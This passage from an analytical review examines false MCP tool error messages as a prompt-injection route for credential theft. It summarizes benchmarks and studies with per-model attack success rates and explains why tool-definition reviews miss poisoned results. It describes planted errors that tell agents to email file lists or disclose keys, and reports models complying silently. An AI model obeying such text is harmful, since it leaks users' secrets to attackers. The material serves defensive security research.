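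The model can only partly check which channel a message came through. The host labels the text as a tool result, but Ye and colleagues found that models do not reliably recognize such labels. The text may also contain a claim that a login service returned status 401 or that a browser window failed to open, and the model cannot confirm either from the message.

The wording of a request doesn't show whether it is genuine either. In the specification's example of URL mode, the message to the user is "Please provide your API key to continue." This is harmless when it accompanies a web address that the host will show to the user. In an ordinary tool result, the same sentence would be a request for the model to find the key.

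**For which secret.** The requested secret is the most useful part of the text to check, because the message has to name it. A project tracker doesn't need an SSH key, for example. The check fails if the attacker asks for something plausible, such as the tracker's own API key, which a malicious tracker server could use to get into the user's account.

The model cannot establish from the text who will receive the credential. It has the name of the tool it is about to call, but names are easy to imitate. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a malicious server called `official-paypal-server`, which a model may mistake for the genuine `paypal-mcp-server`. Even a genuine server may forward the credential to an upstream service that the model has no information about.

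The host can check more than the model can. It has a record of the server's address, whether the server returned status 401, and whether its own token for that server is still valid. If a result includes a claim that this token has expired, the host can check the claim against that record. It can't do the same for the MCP server's token for the tracker, because it never receives that token.

The comparison is also less helpful when the secret is the contents of a file. The elicitation rules restrict requests for credentials, but not for a contract or a customer list, and a translation tool can legitimately request a document. The model therefore has to judge whether the tool needs that particular file for the user's task.

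## Why models act on error messages

A good agent has to pay attention to error messages, because tools frequently fail for ordinary reasons and a model that can read why a call failed can often correct it without bothering the user. Protocol and server developers have therefore tried to give models useful error text, and that work also helps attackers who write false errors.

### Errors as feedback for the model

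Until November 2025, the MCP specification was ambiguous about how to classify errors caused by faulty inputs. It listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors, which the application handles, and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, which the model sees. In August 2025, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (SEP-1303; fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed classifying both as tool execution errors so that the model would always receive an explanation of the error.

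The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that requires a future departure date in the format dd/mm/yyyy. The tool's schema can express the format but not the requirement that the date be in the future, so a model can send a date that passes the schema check and still get a rejection. If the rejection comes back as a protocol error, the model doesn't learn what was wrong. According to the proposal, Cursor typically chose a date in 2024 when the user gave only a day and month, and then repeated the same request three times.

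The Model Context Protocol adopted the change in its November 2025 revision, with the stated purpose of enabling "model self-correction". The same revision says tool execution errors contain "actionable feedback" that a model can use to retry with adjusted parameters, and the July 2026 version keeps that phrase. The description also fits false errors, such as the one from Kosman's weather API, which gave a reason for the failure and a parameter to adjust.

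The July specification treats expired sessions similarly. When a model uses an expired identifier, such as one for an old shopping basket, it advises that the server should report this in a tool execution error so that the model can create a new basket. It is therefore normal for a server to tell a model that something has expired, and for the model to take an extra step and retry. A blog post by the company Alpic, which SEP-1303 cites, encourages developers to write better error messages because a model can use them "just like any other prompt". The advice is sound for honest servers, but a false error can also work because the model uses it as a prompt.

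### How models respond to genuine errors

Models pay attention to errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models attempt 24 multi-step tasks with simulated services, including a file system and a travel booking service. In each run, a software layer broke one tool call so that it returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent.

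The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own. Kraishan concludes that agents notice an explicit error signal but tend to miss a wrong value in the expected format. An extra line in the prompt asking the agent to check every result didn't improve detection.

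The explicit faults in Kraishan's test were error strings, so a model could notice them from the wording alone. Kosman's two attacks also relied on wording, since neither set MCP's error flag. But Kraishan's test doesn't show whether a model would carry out a harmful remedy suggested in an error message, because none of its errors included one.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether models obey error messages. The researchers gave models three kinds of failed call: one that would work if repeated, one that needed a corrected value, and one that the agent could not fix. In some versions, they added a sentence to the error telling the model what to do next. They note that their scores therefore measure how models respond to this guidance, not how well they diagnose a failure unaided.

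Without the sentence, five of the six models in the first study retried a call after a temporary failure in only 0 to 37% of cases. When the tool result included the sentence, five of the six chose the right next step significantly more often on the two kinds of error that an agent can fix.

The same guidance usually worked even better outside the tool result. When Woo and colleagues moved it into a user message and restated the failed call, four of the six models improved further and none did significantly worse. In a second study, guidance in a new user turn worked better than guidance in the tool result for five of seven smaller models and five of six larger ones. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that text is more influential when a model represents it as coming from the user. All 13 models in the two studies are open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply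 to the largest commercial models.

### When the wording of an error matters

Xu and Wu (2026) tested newer commercial models in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They first surveyed the error text in 150 of the most popular MCP servers on GitHub, using OpenAI's Codex agents to classify 3,001 messages from the source code. Of these, 949 contained a next step for the caller. Half of those steps were correct only under conditions the server cannot observe, such as which tools the caller has or whether it is logged in.

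The imbalance was greatest among messages about credentials, where 62 of the 67 that contained a next step called for a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. Xu and Wu observe that server authors often still write such text for the human developers who used the same services before MCP. This makes an attacker's false errors harder to tell from real ones, because a model that works with popular servers will regularly see real errors that send it to a settings file or a login page.

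Xu and Wu took tasks from a public benchmark and replayed each one up to a chosen tool call, which they made fail. They built 168 such scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Each scenario had six error texts, including a bare notice that the operation had failed, a correct next step, a wrong one, and one the agent had no means to carry out. Five OpenAI models each continued from the same saved state three times per text, which gave 15,120 runs. The models could act only through the benchmark's tools and had no terminal or browser.

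When the agent's own call caused the error, the agent could see and fix its mistake, and the text of the error message made little difference. For both missing fields and wrongly formatted numbers, the recovery rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate for the bare notice.

The wording of an error message mattered a great deal when the agent could not see the fault. In the scenarios with expired credentials, agents completed 82% of tasks if the error gave only the cause. When Xu and Wu added an instruction to run a terminal command, the rate fell to 45%, although the agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem. When the error named that tool instead, agents completed 84% of tasks. When agents hit a rate limit and the error told them to wait before retrying, they completed 6% of tasks, because most ended their turn. Naming the call to repeat raised this to 88%. Accurate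 information could also reduce recovery. Agents told only that the operation had failed recovered from the rate limit in 59% of runs, compared with 5% for agents told the true cause.

When an error is false, the model usually depends on the message's text to decide what to do next. In Kosman's weather example, the model's first call was correct, so rereading it would reveal nothing to fix, and the model could rely only on the server's text.

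The added terminal command lowered recovery most for GPT-6 Astra, the newest and largest model, which fell 69 points, from 75% to 6%. GPT-6 Sol lost 39 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 35, while GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the newest generation, lost 26. The drop was smallest for GPT-5.5, at 18 points. In 48 of the 68 runs that Astra ended without a repair, it left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in. Xu and Wu call this literal compliance. In their reading, older models skip a step they cannot perform and work out what the task needs, whereas Astra treats the step as the repair and stops when it cannot carry it out. As support, they cite guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic that their newest models give written instructions more weight than earlier models did.

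The study doesn't show that the most capable models are the easiest to trick with a false error, since all of its errors were honest in tone and none led to a leak. Astra typically stopped and handed the matter back to the user, which would be safe in an attack. But Xu and Wu also observed that agents carried out steps that named one of their own tools, and most coding agents can read files. According to OpenAI guidance that they cite, Astra performs a task only when it knows the task is safe. A model that takes instructions literally but first checks whether they are safe could be more or less vulnerable than its predecessors, and finding out would require a test with errors that suggest harmful remedies.

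Xu and Wu also tried deleting the suggested next step from error messages before the model read them. GPT-6 Luna, given a one-sentence prompt, removed it from all 96 texts they tried, and recovery from expired credentials returned to 82%. However, the prompt keeps every sentence about what went wrong, and Kosman's weather API described the missing key as part of the problem, so that description would probably remain.

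### The case for "implicit authority"

The studies discussed so far use non-malicious errors. Patel and Pai (2026) tested malicious ones in *VATS* and make the stronger claim that error messages carry an "implicit authority" that other tool results lack. They argue that an error puts the model into a "corrective reasoning mode" in which it carries out recovery steps instead of examining them.

In Patel and Pai's tests, the agent is a developer's assistant with five tools, including one for searching code and one for sending email. The attacker controls only the search tool. When the user asks for a search, the tool returns an error with an instruction to email a list of the workspace's files to an outside address before trying again. The list is less sensitive than a private key, and the agent sends it through the email tool rather than in a repeated call to the search tool. Patel and Pai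 count the attack as successful if the model calls the email tool with the attacker's address. If the model answers only in text, a second model judges whether it complied.

For comparison, they wrote three texts that put an instruction in a successful search result. They also used a program to vary the error text one property at a time, such as the kind of failure or the tone. In each round, the program kept the three most successful versions and varied those further. They tested each of the four models on about 40 error texts.

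| Model | Three baseline texts | First error text | All error texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 46% |

Patel and Pai's main result is that the attack succeeds 50% of the time through an error message and 16.7% otherwise. After one round of changes, each of the four models complied with at least one version of the attack, so the best success rate was 100% for every model.

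The models often gave the user no warning. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged the instruction when they complied with it. GPT-5.5 flagged it in 44% of the cases where it complied, but sent the email anyway. A false error could also disrupt the user's task even when the attack failed. Qwen3-Coder refused the first error text but also abandoned the user's search.

The results show that malicious error text can get all four of these models to act on it, at least with a plain system prompt and no other safeguards. The same texts failed in two finished coding products. The results are much weaker evidence that the models act on the text because it is formatted as an error.

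The averages combine opposite results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 went from 0% compliance with the baseline texts to 100% with the first error, as the theory predicts. GPT-5.5 complied with neither kind of text. Qwen3-Coder complied with two of the three baseline texts but refused the first error. The 50% average for that error comes from only four models, two of which complied, so a different response from one model would have changed it to 25% or 75%.

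The texts also differ in content. Patel and Pai write that the baselines contain the same instruction as the errors, but the baseline example they print asks the agent to send the search results for indexing, while the error asks for a list of the workspace's files. More importantly, the search in the baseline example has already succeeded, so the agent can ignore the request and still answer the user. In the error, sending the list is a condition for getting the search to work. A model might comply more often simply because the instruction is presented as necessary for its task, and the same condition might work just as well when attached to a successful but incomplete result. The feedback tool built by Errico and colleagues attached a condition to that kind of result.

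The system prompt may also have contributed. It invites the agent to use its judgement when a tool call fails, and to retry, try another approach or ask the user. It contains no comparable advice about successful calls.

The 100% figure is also hard to compare with the baselines, because it is the best result from a search through dozens of error texts and nobody searched for better baselines. If Patel and Pai had put the three baseline texts through the same rounds of variation, some might also have reached 100%, and Qwen3-Coder was already at 67% without any search. The last column of the table better shows how a typical error text performs. GPT-5.5 complied with 9 of 39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 11 of 40.

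Patel and Pai also looked for the corrective mode in the reasoning that two of the models write before they act. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a step required by procedure in 53% of its traces after an error, and never in the comparison condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the danger in its reasoning when it refused, but did not mention safety at all when it complied. These observations are suggestive, but they come from 15 pairs of runs per model, and Patel and Pai chose texts that had already worked on at least one model. Some of the quoted traces from the comparison condition also refer to an error message or a rate limit, so the two conditions may have differed in how the error was formatted rather than in whether there was one.

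Their conclusion is more careful than their headline, and it describes the existence of a distinct corrective reasoning mode as "speculative".

A simpler explanation, which fits the other studies at least as well, is that a model follows an error message because the message concerns the problem blocking it and the model often has no other information about that problem. This would explain why wording had little effect in Xu and Wu's tests when the agent could see its own mistake, but a large effect when it could not. It also doesn't require models to give tool errors special authority, which would be hard to reconcile with the better results that Woo and colleagues got from user messages. Their comparison doesn't rule out that models give errors more weight than successful tool results, because they did not test the same guidance in a successful result.

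### False claims and false remedies

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models mostly don't accept false statements of fact from tools, which suggests that they don't simply believe whatever tools return. The researchers inserted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into arithmetic and logic problems. They placed the identical sentence in the model's own reasoning, a user message, a tool result or a block labelled as memory. Models were much better at pointing out the mistake when it appeared outside their own reasoning. The most effective external label raised the rate of explicit correction by up to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of problem.

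Chen and colleagues then reversed the test and tried to mislead two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, on problems they had already solved correctly. The models adopted false claims from outside their own reasoning on at most one problem in 30 (3.3%). They adopted false claims from tool results 0 to 3.3% of the time, no more often than they made the same mistake without any false claim. When the claim appeared in its own reasoning, Qwen adopted it 83% of the time.

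This is compatible with the evidence that models act on error text, because a false remedy is harder to check than a false claim. A model can check 5 times 16 by multiplying, and the logic puzzles, though they took several steps, contained everything needed to solve them. But when an error message says a server needs a certain file before it can respond, the model cannot inspect the server's program to check. If the request is plausible, the only direct test is to comply and see whether the call works. That test discloses the secret, and in Kosman's examples it also appears to confirm the claim, because the tool returns the right answer.

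A model that adopts a false sum has to contradict its own calculation, but it can try a false remedy without first establishing that it will work. For genuine errors, a retry usually takes little effort. This comparison is an inference, since Chen and colleagues did not test remedies.

The last experiment weakened this resistance by adding one sentence to the prompt, which ordered Qwen to treat the memory block as true and not to verify it. Qwen then adopted the false claim 70% of the time, up from 3.3%. An attacker who controls only a tool result could not add that sentence to the prompt, but a developer could add a similar instruction by writing a system prompt that tells an agent to trust its tools and follow their error messages.

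### Credentials that no error asked for

An attacker's task would be even easier if agents looked for credentials on their own whenever something blocked them, because the false error would only have to report a block.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes a related increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", although it reports an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as the previous model's. The quoted description covers more than one kind of overreach and doesn't by itself establish that the model searches for passwords or tokens.

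Woo and colleagues tested how a coding agent responds when a data service refuses access, using six tasks with each of two Qwen models. Without added guidance, the smaller model sent the service an average of 7.7 requests per run and the larger one 3.8. The smaller model told the user about the problem in 67% of runs and the larger one in 50%. In the other runs, they wrote a results file with invented data. When the researchers added a message saying that retrying would not help and that the agent should inform the user, the agent sent one request and then informed the user in all 12 runs. The study did not measure whether the agent tried to get access another way.

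Xu and Wu's experiment provides more direct evidence, although it was designed for another purpose. To recover from expired credentials, an agent had to call the login tool with the username and password it had used earlier in the conversation. When told only that no authenticated session existed, the agents did this and completed the task in 82% of runs. When the error message gave no cause, they still did so in 61% of runs. Neither message mentioned a password or a login tool.

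Submitting the credentials was right in this case, because they belonged to the service and the tool was its genuine login tool. But an agent can therefore retrieve a secret from its context and submit it without being asked for one. A malicious server that offers a login tool could exploit this by reporting that the session has ended, in a message that contains nothing suspicious. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would also submit another service's credentials.

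## How often poisoned results succeed in tests

Published success rates for poisoned tool results range from 0% to 100%. They vary because researchers tested different models, gave agents different tasks and counted different outcomes as successes. An attack success rate can include agents that ended a program on the user's computer or repeated a misleading message, neither of which leaks a secret, as well as agents that handed over a private file.

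### How MCP Security Bench tests an agent

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* is the largest of these tests and treats false errors as a separate category. The researchers collected 304 working tools from popular MCP servers and wrote 65 user tasks, such as finding national parks in California with hiking trails. They altered the working tools to make 405 malicious ones. To create a false error, they kept a tool's name, description and parameters but replaced its output with a fixed error message telling the agent to follow instructions to get the result. The instructions came from a short list of attack tasks. The researchers combined the user tasks, malicious tools and attack tasks into 2,000 test cases and ran them on ten models.

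The tools really run, whereas some earlier benchmarks only simulated them. The agent also has two ordinary servers that let it work with files and running programs. For attacks that used false error messages, the researchers judged success by checking the workspace afterwards, such as whether a certain file now contained a phone number. An attack did not count as successful if the agent promised to follow the instruction but failed to do so.

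MSB's false errors are cruder than Kosman's. They give no reason for the failure and don't connect the harmful step to the tool's work, so a more careful attacker might succeed more often. Kosman's weather API returned a temperature once it had the key, but a false-error tool in MSB returns the malicious message every time, so the user never gets an answer from it.

### Results by model

The table gives the attack success rate for four of the twelve attack types. In the last column, the tool is legitimate and the malicious text is in a file the agent retrieves.

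| Model | False error | Posing as the user | Poisoned description | Retrieved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 65.57% | 18.36% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 68.62% | 1.03% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.90% | 46.89% | 66.89% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 91.80% | 2.62% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 63.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 34.14% | 2.07% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 35.08% | 4.92% | 0% |
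| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 7.54% | 52.46% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 42.95% | 4.92% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.33% | 48.85% | 30% |
| Average | 39.21% | 45.69% | 20.21% | 20% |

Four of these models followed the false error in about 65 to 85% of cases, five did so in 17 to 27%, and GPT-5 almost never did, so the 39.21% average for false errors is not typical of any of them.

On average, false errors worked about twice as often as poisoned descriptions. They worked more often on seven of the ten models, several of which hardly ever followed a poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally vulnerable to both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were far more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions. The best place for a developer to put a defence therefore depends on the model.

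The 20% average for retrieved content probably understates how dangerous that text is once a model has read it. Five models never followed the planted instruction, but they also completed only 0 to 10% of the user's tasks in this part of the benchmark. The researchers counted a task as complete if the agent called the tools it needed, so these models may seldom have opened the poisoned file. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed every task and followed the planted instruction in 75% of cases. Judging by the percentages, each model had only 20 of these tests, compared with roughly 300 for false errors.

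The false-error rates also come from tests in which the agent had no honest version of the poisoned tool to choose instead. When the researchers put the genuine tool beside a malicious copy with a similar name, average success fell to 14.62%, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 85.25% to 13.75%. Describing the malicious copy as the best tool available raised the average to 30.38%. These figures are closer to what an attacker could expect when competing with an established server, while the higher false-error rates apply to a user who has connected only the attacker's server.

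Putting the same instruction in both the description and the false error raised average success to 52.86%. The researchers conclude that combined attacks reinforce each other, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B never complied with the description alone, but complied in 27% of cases with the error alone and 66% with both. Qwen3 8B's compliance fell from 67% with the error alone to 22% with both, perhaps because the repetition made the instruction look suspicious. GPT-5 complied with the combination in 49% of cases, about the same as with the description alone.

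The paper's introduction mentions nine models and a peak success rate of 75.83%. That rate does not match the full results for ten models, where the highest average across all attack types is 60.94%, for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

MSB concludes that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because an attack also requires the agent to use tools and follow instructions well. It measures capability by the share of user tasks a model completes while under attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest task completion rate, at 86%, and the highest attack success rate, at 61%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 34% of tasks, and 20% of attacks on it succeeded. Across the ten models, the correlation between average task completion and average attack success, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.8.

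GPT-5 is the obvious exception. It completed 84% of user tasks, nearly as many as DeepSeek-V3.1, but followed only 1.31% of false errors. The correlation between capability and the false-error rate alone is lower, at about 0.5, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only ten models.

The benchmark's design also accounts for part of the overall correlation. One attack adds a tool parameter for the name of the model making the call. An agent that fills in the parameter and calls the tool has both fallen for the attack and used the tool that the user's task required. Across the models, this attack succeeded in 76.5% of cases and agents completed the task in 75.75%. A model good at calling tools will score high on both measures here, regardless of how it responds to malicious instructions in general.

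Low attack success rates for weak models are also hard to interpret. If a small model tries to follow the instructions in a false error message but gives the wrong file path, the workspace doesn't change and the test records a failed attack. The attack failed because the model made a mistake, and a more capable version might leak the data.

The best support for the claim comes from an experiment with Qwen3 8B, a small model that can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it acts. Turning this mode on raised the share of user tasks it completed from 51% to 65% and the average attack success rate from 47% to 57%. The model's size and training were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. But the experiment covers only this model, and the published result combines all the attack types.

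Success rates show no clear pattern by model size alone. False error messages succeeded nearly as often against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as against the 70-billion-parameter version. They succeeded much less often against Qwen3 30B than against Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 30B also completed fewer of the user's tasks.

The results suggest that skill with tools makes a model better able to carry out an attack, but that refusing one takes something else, probably specific training. GPT-5 seems able to refuse instructions in tool results but not those in tool descriptions. OpenAI's policy of giving tool results no authority would help explain this difference. However, GPT-5 also followed instructions in retrieved files in six of 20 cases (30%), and those files reach the model through tool results.

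GPT-5's low rate was also measured with one fixed message. GPT-5.5, a later model, refused the first error text that Patel and Pai tried but complied with some variations of it.

### How many of the attacks leaked data

The headline rates in MSB combine several kinds of harm. A false error in the benchmark carries one of five instructions:

- copy a phone number from a file of personal information into another file
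- save the names of the agent's tools to a file
- write an SSH key, supplied in the message, to a file
- change a phone number in a file
- terminate a running process

Only the task of copying the phone number represents obtaining the user's personal data. Changing a phone number alters such data without disclosing it. Saving the tool names discloses information about the agent that could help an attacker plan, but it doesn't disclose a credential. The SSH task is nearly the reverse of Kosman's attack, in which he had the agent hand over the user's private key. Here the agent writes down a key that the attacker provides, which represents giving the attacker remote access to the computer. The benchmark has the agent save the key in an ordinary text file, so it wouldn't actually give that access.

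The researchers don't give success rates for each task, but the totals put some limits on them. Most models' percentages are consistent with 305 false-error tests, which would be 61 for each of the five tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate would then mean 260 successes. The other four tasks could account for at most 244 of these, so it must have copied the phone number at least 16 times in 61 attempts, or 26%. GPT-5 followed only four false errors across all five tasks, so it can't have copied the number in more than 7% of attempts. For the eight models in between, the share of attempts in which they copied the number could be anything from zero to substantial.

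A successful attack in this task only copies the phone number from one local file to another, so the attacker would still have to collect it. A model might also be more careful with a private key than with a phone number, which would make the success rate lower for credentials than for this task, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguished attempts to steal data from other attacks. They took recorded sequences of tool calls from ToolBench, a public benchmark, cut them off partway, inserted an attack into the last tool response and let the model continue. The attacks tried to steal the user's data, replace the task's instructions or dictate the agent's output. Each kind had 200 test cases or was part of a set of that size.

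The attempts to steal data succeeded far more often than the others on all nine models:

| Attack in the tool response | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the user's data | 77.8% | 98.8% | 86.0% |
| Replacing the instructions | 9.5% | 51.2% | 26.0% |
| Dictating the output | 7.2% | 37.0% | 34.7% |

A single average over these attacks would have hidden how readily the models disclosed data. The thefts also did little damage to the user's task in most cases. GPT-4o completed 73.1% of tasks when the tool response contained an attempt to steal data, compared with 75.5% without one. When the attack tried to replace the instructions, its completion rate fell from 78.2% to 49.4%. A user is more likely to notice that an agent has stopped doing its task than that it has leaked data while completing it.

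Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether an attack had succeeded, which is less reliable than checking where the data went. The models they tested are also old and include GPT-3.5-Turbo. I would therefore give little weight to the exact percentages, but the success rates for data theft and the other attacks differ so much that an average over mixed attack tasks is a poor guide to how often data leaks.

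Xiong and colleagues found that in all three open model families, the larger version gave up data less often than the smaller one but was worse at resisting attempts to dictate its output. They attribute the second result to the larger version's stronger tendency to follow anything that resembles a normal user instruction.

### The same attack in different hosts

Benchmarks usually run a model in a simple program that the researchers wrote, whereas real hosts add their own system prompts and package data in their own ways. To test the effect of real hosts, Zhao and colleagues ran malicious servers in Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent, an open-source framework for building agents. They used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in ten combinations of host and model. For each combination they repeated an attack 15 times, each time in a new conversation.

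Zhao and colleagues' attack through tool output succeeded in all 150 trials. This is the highest figure in any of these studies, but it doesn't measure how often credentials were stolen. They attribute the result to hosts putting tool output straight into the model's context and to all the models passing malicious content on to the user. An agent can pass on such content without reading a private file or making another tool call.

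The result matters most for attacks that get the model to ask the user for a secret. The model only has to repeat a false request for a password, which these models seem to do readily. The trials didn't measure whether a person would then type the password.

The tool-output attack always worked, so its results can't show whether one host offers more protection than another. Another attack in the study, a poisoned tool description, worked on GPT-4o in all 15 trials in fast-agent and in none in Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues kept the same model but replaced fast-agent's system prompt with Cursor's, the success rate dropped from 100% to 6.7% (one trial in 15), so the drop came from the host's instructions.

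The way a host packages data can also matter. MCP servers can offer "resources", such as a log file, which the user or the host selects and adds to the conversation. A poisoned resource succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in every trial in Claude Desktop but in only 13.3% of trials in fast-agent. Claude Desktop supplies the resource as a text file, while fast-agent inserts it into the user's input. Zhao and colleagues ran further experiments and concluded that this packaging affects how a model interprets the text. This result is surprising because Ye and colleagues found that commands work better when a model represents them as coming from the user. The findings might differ because Zhao and colleagues' example of a poisoned resource gives a false reassurance about security problems in a log instead of issuing a command.

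Guo and colleagues tested an attack closer to a false error message. In their example, a weather tool returns an error with an instruction for the agent to verify its identity through an administrator's tool that does not exist. They report that the tool-return attack succeeded in nine of ten runs. A poisoned web page succeeded in eight of ten, and an instruction in a tool description to read sensitive files succeeded every time.

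These results come from too few runs to establish a ranking. Nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and almost 100%, and the tool result and the web page differ by only one run. In another comparison, Guo and colleagues found tool results significantly more effective than poisoned web pages or datasets, and plain text more effective than encoded commands. They suggest that models treat tool results as feedback that the system has already verified. They don't name the model they tested or define success for this attack, so their figures are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it works.

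Guo and colleagues also give each attack an "efficacy" score. The tool-return attack scores only 1.96, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring attack, despite its 90% success rate. The score also includes an attack's risk level, how long its effects last and how difficult it is to carry out, and the tool-return attack loses points because its effects are immediate rather than lasting. But a stolen key could remain useful for months, so the score would be a poor measure of the harm from a false error message that makes an agent disclose one.

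### A trial on two finished products

In the most encouraging result, Patel and Pai's false errors, which had worked on models used directly through an API, all failed against two finished coding agents. The agents were Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.5, each with a file of instructions for the repository it was working in. Both flagged the message as an attempt to extract data.

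Patel and Pai offer two explanations. One is that the products had safeguards that the plain models lacked, namely the instructions in the repository and rules that flag certain commands for the user's approval. The other is that the agents didn't need the poisoned tool. It was supposed to search code, and both products have a built-in command for that. When the tool returned an error, the agent could ignore the error and search another way.

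If the safeguards stopped the attack, they should also help when a false error comes from another tool, such as a company's private database, but if the built-in search stopped it, the safeguards might not help there because the agent would have no other way to get the data. Patel and Pai acknowledge that the agents might have failed without the alternative tools. They didn't run the trial with only the search switched off or only the repository instructions removed, so the result can't separate the two causes.

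Patel and Pai also don't state how many times they ran each product, so a success rate of zero is hard to interpret. If they made ten attempts, a true success rate of up to about 26% would be compatible with the result, and with 100 attempts the limit would be about 3%. They had also developed the texts against plain models, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the product. The trial does show that a product can resist poisoned text even when its underlying model fails a simple test. Patel and Pai expect developers who build their own agents with a framework such as LangChain to remain exposed unless they add similar safeguards.

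### Older models and newer ones

Apart from the trial on finished products, these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In more recent tests, most of the models Ye and colleagues studied rarely uploaded the file of secrets, while Patel and Pai found at least one false error that worked on each of their four models. The two studies used different messages requesting different data, and Patel and Pai searched for wordings that worked, so the results don't conflict.

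Differences in method also affect the figures that developers publish about their own models, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5 Mini. To compare such a figure with the ones above, a reader would need to know whether the malicious text arrived in a tool result, whether the attacker could revise it after a failure, whether the company tested the model alone or a complete product, and whether success meant that a secret left the user's control. The text's location can make a large difference. In MSB, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1.31% or 48.85% of the time, depending on where the instruction appeared.

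### From test results to real thefts

In all these studies, the researchers wrote the malicious text themselves. Patel and Pai used an email address that could not receive mail, and the phone number in MSB belonged to an invented person. The success rates therefore measure how often an attack works once an agent has received a poisoned result. They don't measure how often ordinary users' agents receive one, which depends on how many attackers try it and how many people connect to the attackers' servers.

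The Postmark theft shows that attackers do steal data through MCP, but neither that case nor the Context7 flaw is an example of an agent disclosing a secret because of a false error message.

A shortage of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody uses the attack. In Kosman's version, the user gets the right answer and has no reason to complain. The server can return the false error once and behave normally when an investigator tries the tool. If somebody later misuses the stolen key, its owner may suspect an infected computer or a leaked password before suspecting the weather tool. An investigator would need logs with the full text of the tool results and the arguments the agent sent, because a log of tool names alone would show only a weather lookup, a file read and another weather lookup.

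## Why reviews of tool definitions miss poisoned results

Users and companies usually check an MCP tool before anyone uses it, which is called an install-time review. A person reads the tool's description, a scanner searches its definition for suspicious text, or a developer looks through its code. A tool returns a false error only after the agent has called it, so a review that covers only the definition can't detect the error.

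Other checks can find false errors that a review of tool definitions misses. Source code can contain the text of a false error, and a trial call can trigger one. The table shows whether each check can reveal a false error for each of the three positions an attacker can hold.

| Check | What it covers | Attacker publishes the server | Attacker changes a server after approval | Attacker controls the upstream service |
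|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | The description, and sometimes the parameters | No | No | No |
| Text scanner | The definition | No | No | No |
| Fingerprint comparison | The definition now and at approval | No | Only indirectly, if the definition changes too | No |
| Signed definition | The definition and who signed it | No, because attackers can sign their own tools | Only indirectly, if the definition changes too | No |
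| Source-code review | The server's code | Yes, if the text is in the code | Only if someone reviews the new code | No, but it can reveal missing checks |
| Trial calls | The results returned during the trial | Yes, if the false error appears in the trial | Only if someone repeats the trial after the change | Yes, if the false error appears in the trial |

### Approval by a person

A user who approves a tool relies on what the server declares about it. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for assessing the risks of open-source MCP servers, cites earlier user studies that found that many users had difficulty identifying malicious servers.

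Reading the definitions more carefully would not solve the problem, though. The description of Kosman's weather tool correctly states that it returns the weather for a date, but the user can't learn from it what the weather API will return.

### What scanners read

A scanner can at least read the whole tool definition, and it needs to, because attackers can hide instructions outside the description. Kosman tested four ways of doing this in Cursor. When he put instructions in a parameter's type, Cursor rejected the tool. When he put them in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow them, but Cursor rejected the call. The attack worked when he added an invented field to the definition, and again when he gave a parameter a name that implied it should contain the user's private key. All four would have escaped a scanner that read only descriptions, but the text was in the definition,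 so reading every field could have exposed it.

A false error is not in any of these fields. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses Cisco's mcp-scanner as an example of a scanner that a security team could deploy today. In the study's setup, it runs before the agent does and checks the list of tools that a server advertises. It applies ten sets of pattern-matching rules, including sets for credential harvesting and data exfiltration. Those rules might well catch a request for an SSH key in a tool's description, but they would miss the same request in a result because they are not applied to results.

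According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences operate, Cisco's scanner can also analyse the meaning of the text. That should help with unusual wording, but not with text the server has yet to send.

### A test of two scanners

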